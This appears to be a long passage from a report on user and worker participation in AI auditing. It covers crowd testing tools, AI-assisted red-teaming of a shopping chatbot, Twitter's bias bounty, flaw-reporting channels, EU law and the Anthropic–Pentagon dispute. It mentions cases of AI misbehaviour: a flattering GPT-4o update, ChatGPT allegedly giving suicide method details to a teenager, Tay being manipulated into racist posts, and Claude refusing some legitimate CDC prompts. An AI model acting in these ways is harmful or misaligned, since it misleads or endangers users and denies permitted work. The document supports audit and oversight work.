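*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that supports the steps from exploring to verifying. Testers enter two prompts for an image generator and see the results side by side. They can return to their earlier attempts, browse 50 examples from expert audits, and see which topics other testers have neglected. The report form asks what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like without the fault. Developers needn't adopt the remedy this last answer suggests, but it often clarifies the tester's objection.

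For the evaluation, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and produced 164 reports. About three-quarters of the reports compared different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until they compared them with images of "Indian people" and saw that the Pakistani images were much worse in quality.

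The reports covered a narrow range of subjects. Of the 205 tags that named an affected group, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Students who viewed more of the expert examples reported more faults for each prompt they tried, but they often submitted slight variations on the examples. Keener students may also have viewed more examples and reported more faults anyway.

The researchers then paid 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers could understand why the reporter found an image harmful. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most checkers did not, perhaps because few of them belonged to the reporter's minority group. A report that few checkers understand should therefore go to someone from the group concerned before anyone discards it.

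Ten industry practitioners read the reports and said they could act on them. However, the practitioners did not have to fix any faults, and no comparison group tested the generator without WeAudit. The study is good evidence that people with little training can write reports that developers understand. It is still unclear whether they find more faults with WeAudit than with a blank form.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

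AI can do part of the testing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot fail, for instance by getting it to invent product details or give dangerous advice. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half started with the helpers. One helper suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures, and the third drafted the report.

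| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Attempts the students judged successful | 11 | 51 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average student's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with AI suggestions. Thirty students did better with AI, but 6 did worse and 35 found nothing with or without it. Several students said the suggestions helped them start, but 6 found that they began to imitate the suggestions.

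The students judged their own success, so the helper that flagged failures may have influenced the result. It flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, and in 264 of these the students entered the same type of failure as the helper. Yet they counted only 51 attempts as successes. At least 213 records therefore carried a failure label that didn't match the student's own judgment, and a company that added up the labels would greatly overcount failures. The students also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The helpers and the chatbot both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

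These results support using AI to suggest tests, but not to judge the answers before the tester does. Testers could record their own judgement of an answer before seeing what the AI flagged. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. The practitioners wanted to be able to rerun a test that had found a fault after the fault was fixed, which would allow every later version to be checked for the faults users had found.

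### Twitter's bias bounty of 2021

A *bias bounty* is a contest with prizes for finding unfair or harmful behaviour in an AI system. Twitter ran what it called the industry's first, on the cropping software that its users had criticised. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security faults, could enter between 30 July and 6 August (Twitter, 2021). Entrants received the model and its code, and had to demonstrate harms beyond those the company had already identified. Four judges from AI and computer security scored the entries by the type of harm, the damage it could do and the number of people it could affect.

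Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) lists the prizes, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries.

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slim, young, feminine and light-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely focused on people with white hair in group pictures |
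| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | A simple border around a picture prevented cropping |

Twitter's earlier tests had focused on race and gender, so the findings on age and language were new to the company. Other entries concerned veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities.

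Twitter made the main repair before the contest. In May 2021, it began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. The users who complained in 2020 therefore achieved more than the prize-winners. After the contest, Twitter said it would use the scoring system in its own risk assessments. In November 2022, the company dismissed the whole team that ran the contest during mass layoffs, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*.

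The journalist Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm rather than those that arrange the timeline or match users with advertisements. He also criticised the pay. More than 30 individuals and teams entered, and about 25 received nothing. Although a member of Twitter's ethics team said of the findings, "It would have taken us a year," the whole prize fund came to roughly two weeks' wages for a software engineer.

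A bounty also reaches only some users. A high-school student took part, and some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, but someone who couldn't work with code would have found it difficult to compete. Other companies have since held bias bounties, according to Communications of the ACM's *First, There Were Bug Bounties. Now, Here Come the Bias Bounties*. A bounty is useful alongside an audit with recruited users, but it is a poor replacement for one.

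### Paying and protecting testers

Paying testers only for the reports they submit leaves much of their work unpaid. In the WeAudit study, students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some who submitted few reports wrote ones that practitioners found especially valuable. The 45 students spent about 30 hours in total on 164 reports, or 11 minutes per report. At that rate, a company that budgets €18 an hour would set a fee of €3.30 per report. A tester who spends 40 minutes on one difficult fault would then earn €3.30, compared with €12 if she were paid by the hour. Practitioners worried that some people paid by the hour would only pretend to explore, but a record of the prompts they tried would expose most of this.

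Testing can also be distressing. Deng and colleagues compare it to content moderation, which can cause lasting psychological harm to the people who review the material. The people best able to recognise an insult are often those it targets, so recruiting testers by identity concentrates the distress on people who already get more than their share of abuse. A company should describe the material before anyone agrees to see it, blur images until the tester chooses to look, and pay testers in full even if they stop early. Rerunning saved tests after each update also helps, because nobody has to provoke the same insult again.

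Testers may also object to what the company does with their findings. Someone who tests a face-recognition system to protect her community may not want her work to help the company sell it to the police. The company should state in the consent form how it will use testers' reports and whether testers may publish them.

### Reporting faults after release

No test before release covers everything users will do, so a company also needs ways to hear from them afterward. Four channels are common, each with a different purpose.

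- *Feedback buttons* sit inside the product and take seconds to use.
- *Appeals* ask the company to reverse a particular decision, such as blocking an account.
- *Flaw-disclosure programmes* let outsiders report weaknesses in detail, usually with rules on when they may publish them.
- *Incident databases* are public collections of cases in which AI has caused harm or come close to it.

An appeal differs from other reports because the person wants a remedy for their own case. If software wrongly closes a seller's account, reducing mistakes in the next version does not reopen it. The appeal should go to someone who can reopen the account and who did not rely on the same software to close it.

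Feedback buttons are widespread but inconsistent. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) shows forms from eBay, Anthropic's Claude, Google's AI summaries and Amazon's shopping assistant, and notes that companies have no common standard for them. Researchers know little about what users would like to report or how they experience these forms.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in detail, including those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, security organisations and incident databases. It defines a flaw broadly as any condition that could lead to a breach of a safety or security policy or to another undesirable effect, whether or not it has already hurt someone. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 systems allowed anonymous reports, while 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations.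 OpenAI's form for security faults allowed both disclosure and coordination, but its form for harmful content, which an ordinary user is more likely to need, allowed neither.

Even people experienced in AI research often did not know where to report a fault. When a fault affected several companies' models, the finder had to fill in a different form for each company. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same fault.

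Their tool, FLARE-AI, replaces the separate forms with one that has six required fields. Users first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw, and whether the report involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool directs users to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, users choose which developers, security bodies and databases should receive the report. Sending it to several at once makes it harder for one company to suppress it. The designers consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try prototypes on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

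### What companies do with the reports

Companies react when many users are angry. In April 2025, complaints led OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that this fault was so serious and widespread that people noticed it without any formal system for collecting reports. A fault that affects one user in a thousand would not cause the same outcry. The paper therefore proposes a permanent mechanism that collects individual reports about a system and looks for patterns as they accumulate, so that users can learn that others have the same problem.

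There is less evidence about individual reports. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged as containing errors, but users can't tell whether theirs were included. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance. A few had reported harmful experiences to the companies, which deflected their complaints, blamed them or didn't answer. One had tried support channels, community forums and the developers themselves, on more than one platform. A handful of interviews can't establish how common this is, and companies seldom publish the figures that could, such as the share of reports they answer and the share that lead to a change.

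Incident databases provide some outside scrutiny. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses their records to classify how companies responded to harm. One record concerns a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly gave him details of methods and at times discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI later said it was working on easier access to emergency services, contact with trusted people and stronger protection for teenagers. The study classes these longer-term changes as "announced only". An entry that ends with a company's promise doesn't show whether the company kept it, so the databases would be more useful if someone followed up on entries after six months.

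Leaving a report unanswered also harms the company, because people who hear nothing have little reason to report the next fault. A minimum standard would be to give the person a reference number and a date by which somebody will have read the report, and to tell them when the case is closed whether the company reproduced the fault and what it did.

### Why raw counts mislead

A company that repairs the most-reported faults first tends to favour its largest groups of users. Suppose a voice assistant has 1,000 users with a regional accent and 10,000 without it. Forty people with the accent and 60 without it report that the assistant misunderstands them. People without the accent sent more reports, but their reporting rate is only 0.6% (60 ÷ 10,000), compared with 4% (40 ÷ 1,000) for people with it. The fault appears to be nearly seven times as common among people with the accent.

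Even the rates may be wrong, because groups also differ in how willing they are to report. Someone may stay silent because she doubts that anybody will read her complaint, can't write easily in the language of the form, or blames herself for the fault. If we know what share of affected people report, we can estimate how many there really are:

people affected = reports ÷ share of affected people who report

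Imagine that people with the accent are fed up and 80% of those affected complain, while only 10% do so in the larger group.

| | With the accent | Without the accent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports | 40 | 60 |
| Share of affected people who report | 80% | 10% |
| People affected | 50 | 600 |
| True rate | 5% | 6% |

The large difference disappears, and the fault turns out to be slightly more common in the larger group. If the reporting pattern had been reversed, the gap would have been wider than it first appeared. A company can't tell from the reports alone what share of affected users reported the fault, so it has to ask a random sample of users in each group whether they have met the fault and whether they reported it, or test the assistant directly with recordings of both accents.

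Either comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group, and all the practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had trouble collecting such data for legal and privacy reasons. WeAudit partly addresses this with a box that testers tick if a fault is relevant to their own identity. That helps developers interpret a report, but it doesn't give them the number of users in each group, which they need to calculate rates. A direct test is often better because the company can run it without asking customers about their backgrounds.

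#### Organised false reports

Users can also manipulate the counts. For example, a few hundred people who dislike a chatbot's lawful answer about abortion could report it as dangerous every day until the developer makes the chatbot refuse the question. The danger is greatest if a system reacts to users without anyone checking. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users had it producing racist and misogynistic posts within 24 hours, and Microsoft shut it down.

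A company can limit the damage by counting people instead of reports, looking for identical wording, and reproducing a fault before acting on it. It shouldn't discard reports just because many arrive at once, since the genuine complaints about GPT-4o also arrived within a few days. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded notices about illegal content, and then to temporarily stop processing their notices.

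### Users' legal routes in the EU

Someone who gets no satisfactory answer from a company can sometimes complain to a public authority or demand an explanation. In the European Union, these rights come mainly from the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act.

| Route | What a person can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act | No right to a personal remedy |
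| AI Act, Article 86 | Obtain an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Covers only significant decisions based on most of the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Learn the logic behind an automated decision, have a human review it, and contest it | Generally covers only significant decisions made without real human involvement |
| GDPR, Article 77 | Complain to a data protection authority | The complaint must concern personal data |
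| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Appeal against a platform's moderation decision, then go to an outside dispute body | The outside body's decision isn't binding, and small platforms are generally exempt |

If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, the GDPR lets her ask how it reached the result, and the bank normally has one month to reply. If no person was meaningfully involved, she can also state her case to someone with the authority to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice strengthened these rights in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score from an outside agency can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 it added that the person must be able to understand the explanation, so handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the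 company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The AI Act's right to an explanation can also apply when a human made the final decision, which would help a job applicant whose recruiter followed a software ranking. People may not be able to make much use of this right yet, because the main rules for these high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027. The GDPR's rules may also change, since the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025.

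All these routes require people to know that AI played a part, but a rejected applicant may never suspect it. An explanation doesn't reverse a decision, and a human reviewer who sees the software's answer first may repeat it. The laws also focus on decisions about individuals, breaches of specific rules and the handling of personal data. A user who finds that a chatbot flatters her, or draws every professor as a man, often has no individual right to have it fixed and must rely on the company's own reporting channel.

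## Dividing responsibility with business customers

Business customers have more leverage than individual users, because they can negotiate before they buy and can choose another supplier. They also share responsibility for what the system does, since they choose where to use it and who checks its output.

### Why neither side can judge a system alone

The developer of an AI system knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests, while the business that uses the system knows whom it will affect, what staff do with its output and how much harm a mistake does. For example, software that ranks job applicants may do well in the developer's tests but badly at a bakery whose best applicants send two-line CVs. The bakery can see that good people are missing from its shortlist, but it needs the developer to find out why, and the developer never sees the shortlist.

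Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, takes a similar view. In *How the Partnership Between AI Developers and Deployers Advances AI Governance*, its chief legal officer, Rich Sauer, argues that developers usually lack access to their customers' data and don't make the hiring decisions, while customers usually don't design the tools. This is accurate, but it also suits Workday, because customers then share the blame when software ranks people unfairly.

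### A hiring tool, from purchase to correction

Suppose a supermarket chain wants software that ranks applicants for jobs in its shops. Before signing, the chain asks how well the software works for different groups. The developer shares its test results and says it has little data on people returning to work after a career break. It then explains the settings, and the chain chooses to give extra weight to recent experience.

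The chain next tries the software on 1,000 old applications. The software shortlists 58 of the 200 applicants with a career break (29%) and 240 of the other 800 (30%), a difference small enough to be chance. Only the chain can run this test, since it has the applications, but the developer should help design it because recruiters may not know how many applications they need to detect a difference.

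After launch, the chain repeats the comparison every three months. In the third round, the software shortlists only 30 of the 200 applicants with a career break (15%), but still 240 of the other 800 (30%). A shop manager also complains that a former employee he hoped to rehire, who had spent two years caring for her mother, ranked near the bottom. The chain stops using the rankings and sends the developer its figures, its settings and some anonymised applications.

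The developer traces the fault to a recent update. The new version predicts how long an applicant will stay and treats gaps in a CV as a bad sign. The effect was too small for the developer's tests to detect under the default settings, but the chain had given extra weight to recent experience, which penalised the same gaps a second time. The developer removes the prediction, and the chain reruns its test before turning the rankings back on.

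The chain still has to deal with the people it wrongly rejected, since only the chain can offer them an interview. At the old rate, 58 of the 200 would have reached the shortlist, so about 28 missed out. Recruiters can't tell from the figures which 28, so they have to reread all 170 rejected applications.

The chain could have caught the fault much earlier if the developer had announced the update and the chain had repeated its test that day.

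### What the EU AI Act requires of each side

From December 2027, the AI Act will divide the main duties for recruitment software, a high-risk use, as follows.

| Duty | Provider (the developer) | Deployer (the business customer) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups (Article 13) | Follow the instructions (Article 26(1)) |
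| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Appoint overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (Article 26(2)) |
| Data | Train and test on data suited to the purpose (Article 10) | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative (Article 26(4)) |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life (Article 72) | Watch how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26(5) and (6)) |
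| Faults and incidents | Correct breaches of the Act, inform deployers where applicable, and report serious incidents to the authorities (Articles 20 and 73) | Tell the provider of a serious incident immediately, then the authorities (Article 26(5)) |

The word "authority" in the oversight rule matters because a recruiter who has to justify in writing every departure from the ranking, but never has to justify following it, will usually follow it.

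Under Article 26(5), a deployer must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

Under Article 3, a *serious incident* includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement.

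The fault in the supermarket's ranking of applicants might count as a serious incident if most applicants with career breaks are women, because the ranking could then be unlawful sex discrimination. The chain would have to consider this legal question before anyone had found the technical cause, and a cautious manager might prefer not to look too closely. It is therefore safer for the contract to require the customer to report any unexplained difference to the developer, whether or not it might be a serious incident.

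#### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a customer in three situations.

- The customer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. This means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose.
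- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The supermarket does not become a provider by adjusting settings the developer planned for. It would probably become one if it used the ranking software to choose whom to dismiss, or instructed a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. It would then need technical documentation, a risk-management system and an assessment that the software complies with the Act, which few supermarkets could produce.

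The original developer must normally supply information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores this restriction can therefore take on all of a provider's duties without much of the information it needs to fulfil them.

### Contract terms and working arrangements

The Act gives deployers information and someone to notify, but no right to inspect a model or delay an update. Customers who want more have to negotiate for it. Five arrangements can give them some influence.

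- *Documentation* can go beyond the legal minimum, for instance by including test results for the customer's own settings.
- *Audit rights* let the customer, or an outside auditor, examine tests, logs and sometimes the model. Developers may resist because an audit can expose trade secrets or other customers' data. One auditor reporting to all customers would reduce this risk and cost less.
- *Notice of model changes* gives the customer time to test a new version while the old one still runs. The contract needs an exception for urgent security repairs.
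- A *customer advisory board* is a group of customers that meets the developer's managers regularly to comment on plans.
- *Early-access programmes* let selected customers try a model before general release, when the developer can still change it.

Documentation and audits inform business customers, while advisory boards and early access are ways to consult them. Customers gain decision authority only if the contract also lets them refuse an update or leave without penalty.

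Another weakness of advisory boards is that the developer usually chooses the members and the agenda. A board for hiring software would probably consist of large employers, who might ask for faster ranking of applicants but would not have to apply for jobs through the software themselves. The developer could invite an organisation that represents jobseekers, or at least publish the board's requests and its own replies.

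Most contracts are confidential, so it is hard to tell how often customers obtain any of these terms. Vendors' descriptions of partnership don't provide enough evidence either. Sauer, for example, gives no figures on how many customers can audit a model or refuse an update.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon receives Anthropic's model Claude. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before approving it for use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. A deployed version does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. This account rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. The Pentagon therefore had the protection the supermarket lacked, but a buyer of its size is a poor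 guide to what an ordinary employer can obtain.

The order also describes a problem at a smaller government customer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the US public-health agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to enable uses suited to the agency's mission. A disease-control agency can have good reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse, so a customer that asks for fewer limits is not always asking for less safety.

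### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon also wanted fewer limits, but Anthropic refused to remove two of them. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could identify and strike a target by itself.

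In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

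#### The arguments

Anthropic based its position mainly on what it knew about the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said it was not second-guessing military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

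The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. An official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request exceptions, which could be unworkable in combat. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

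The dispute involved limits set by contract and limits built into the model. The contract banned surveillance and autonomous warfare, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans on the Pentagon's systems. Claude's training, however, can make it refuse some tasks even if a contract allows them. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives considerable weight to these built-in limits.

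#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The District Court in California ruled on 27 August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on 25 September.

| Question | District Court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference does the law cover? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
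| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The government had no specific reason to expect sabotage | The Pentagon had ample support for thinking so, because it could not be sure Claude would perform as needed |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No. Anthropic had no proper hearing beforehand | Yes. Anthropic received prompt notice and a chance to respond |
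| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The difference in legal wording may explain part of the disagreement, but the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals judges' point that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through two years of public advocacy and acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Rita Lin in California noted that Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Both facts would also fit a third explanation, that the Pentagon used the designation as a bargaining tool.

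The technical argument was that nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. This unpredictability is a good reason for a customer to test carefully, but it applies to every supplier. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. It also changed its account of the danger, from Anthropic shutting Claude down during an operation to Anthropic supplying a sabotaged update. The record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would miss such an update.

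The Pentagon's case is stronger on reliability. A commander who doesn't know whether the terms permit an operation has a practical problem even if the supplier means no harm. Joel Thayer makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Thayer and Lin disagreed about whether the Pentagon could also designate Anthropic a security risk.

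The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

#### The current position

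The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It does not cancel the California court's order against the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The government's appeal in California was still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned in its petition that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three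 major cases since 2018.

Congress could also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that in July a defence bill contained language that would prevent the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### When customers and affected people want different things

Customers can press for more safety or for less, and the same customer may do both. The supermarket that complained about career breaks might later ask for a filter to screen out applicants who are likely to take sick leave. A developer that treats every request from a paying customer as useful feedback would build the filter. Advisory boards and early access make this more likely, because they bring the developer closer to its customers but not to the applicants.

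In the Pentagon's case, the affected people include Americans the government might watch and people abroad a weapon might wrongly target. The Pentagon can reply that it answers to an elected president, while Anthropic's executives answer to no voters. That argument is serious for Americans, though elections are a slow way to object to a secret programme, and weaker for people abroad, who have no vote. Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, supported Anthropic in court, but only after the negotiations had failed.

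A large buyer can also make refusal very expensive. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that the government's measures, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the $200 million agreement. Smaller developers might give in sooner.

A developer that refuses to loosen its limits may not protect anyone if a competitor takes the contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival. Legal limits would bind every supplier and the customer. Until such laws exist, developers could publish the exceptions they grant to large customers, as far as secrecy allows, so that outsiders can object.

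## What the law requires employers to tell and ask workers

A call-centre agent has no contract with the developer of the software that scores her calls, and changing jobs is harder for her than changing supplier is for a customer. Her influence over the software depends largely on what the law requires her employer to do before turning it on.

Such software is an example of *algorithmic management*, the use of software instead of a human manager to assign, monitor or evaluate work. In October 2026 a Eurobarometer survey, one of the EU's regular opinion polls, found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management. The survey left out the largest companies. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 36% used it to monitor performance and productivity. That must mean 36% of the companies using the technology, because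 the survey's figure for customer service is 47%, which is more than the 42% that use it at all. About 15% of the companies surveyed therefore monitor performance and productivity this way (0.42 × 0.36).

### Four rights, applied to call scoring

Workers can have a right to be informed, to be consulted, to have an expert's help, or to agree or refuse. Suppose a company wants software that scores every customer call out of 100.

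| Right | What happens before the software starts | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Management tells agents that software will score their calls | Everything it planned |
| To be consulted | Agents' representatives see the plans, ask questions and give an opinion | Go ahead against their advice |
| To have an expert's help | A specialist whom the representatives trust checks, for example, whether agents with a regional accent score lower | Go ahead, but with the results on record |
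| To agree or refuse | Management and representatives settle the terms, for instance that scores can't affect pay | Nothing until they agree or a neutral body decides |

Only the right to agree or refuse gives workers authority over the decision. Help from an expert makes the other rights more useful, because representatives who don't understand how the software works can contribute little to a consultation about it.

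Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis, software that rates the mood of a conversation. Representatives said that these ratings could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%, or £80 on a monthly bonus of £200. Some agents could not find out why their scores had dropped. Developers and managers usually told them that the software analysed only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to accents. The interviews don't establish which account is correct, so a right to an expert would help because the expert could test the software.

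AI scoring has also spread to more sensitive conversations. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, uses an OpenAI model to assess more than 50 aspects of calls with clients, many of whom are recently bereaved, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Co-op Legal Services Uses an OpenAI Model to Score Probate Calls* (2026). Managers use the scores to analyse employees' performance. The company says the AI is a support tool and does not make decisions.

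### EU rules in December 2026

#### The AI Act

The AI Act gives workers the weakest of the four rights. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. The article does not require the employer to ask their opinion, and it sets no minimum notice period, so an email the day before would apparently be enough. Like the other main high-risk rules, this duty will apply from December 2027. Member states may pass laws that protect workers better.

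One of the Act's bans already applies to some call scoring. Since February 2025 the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as the voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger. The ban doesn't cover software that analyses only a written transcript or software that tracks the customer's anger. An agents' representative should therefore ask first whether the software analyses the sound of the agent's voice or just the words.

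#### Data-protection law

The GDPR already applies to call scoring because recordings and scores are personal data. The employer must tell agents what it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for agents, the employer must assess that risk before monitoring begins. During the assessment, it must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", which leaves a reluctant employer a lot of discretion.

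The GDPR's limits on automated decisions are stricter, and they clearly cover dismissal by software. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) discusses a harder case, in which an employer uses software to rank employees for promotion. After the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores, the employer may be breaking the law if a manager merely signs off the ranking. In the Eurobarometer survey, 90% of companies said that people make the decisions, and 2% of decisions were fully automated. These are the employers' own descriptions, and a court could classify some of the decisions differently. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic.

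In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each for scoring riders and allocating work without explaining the process well enough or giving riders enough opportunity to challenge the results.

Even full compliance with data-protection law can leave workers with a bad system. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that an employer can handle everybody's data properly and still set unreasonable targets. For example, a call-centre agent who knows exactly how the software calculates her score may still have 20 seconds too few for each call.

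#### The Platform Work Directive

People who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, have much stronger rights on paper. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to explain in writing which automated systems they use, what these monitor and which factors affect decisions. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. These protections also cover self-employed couriers.

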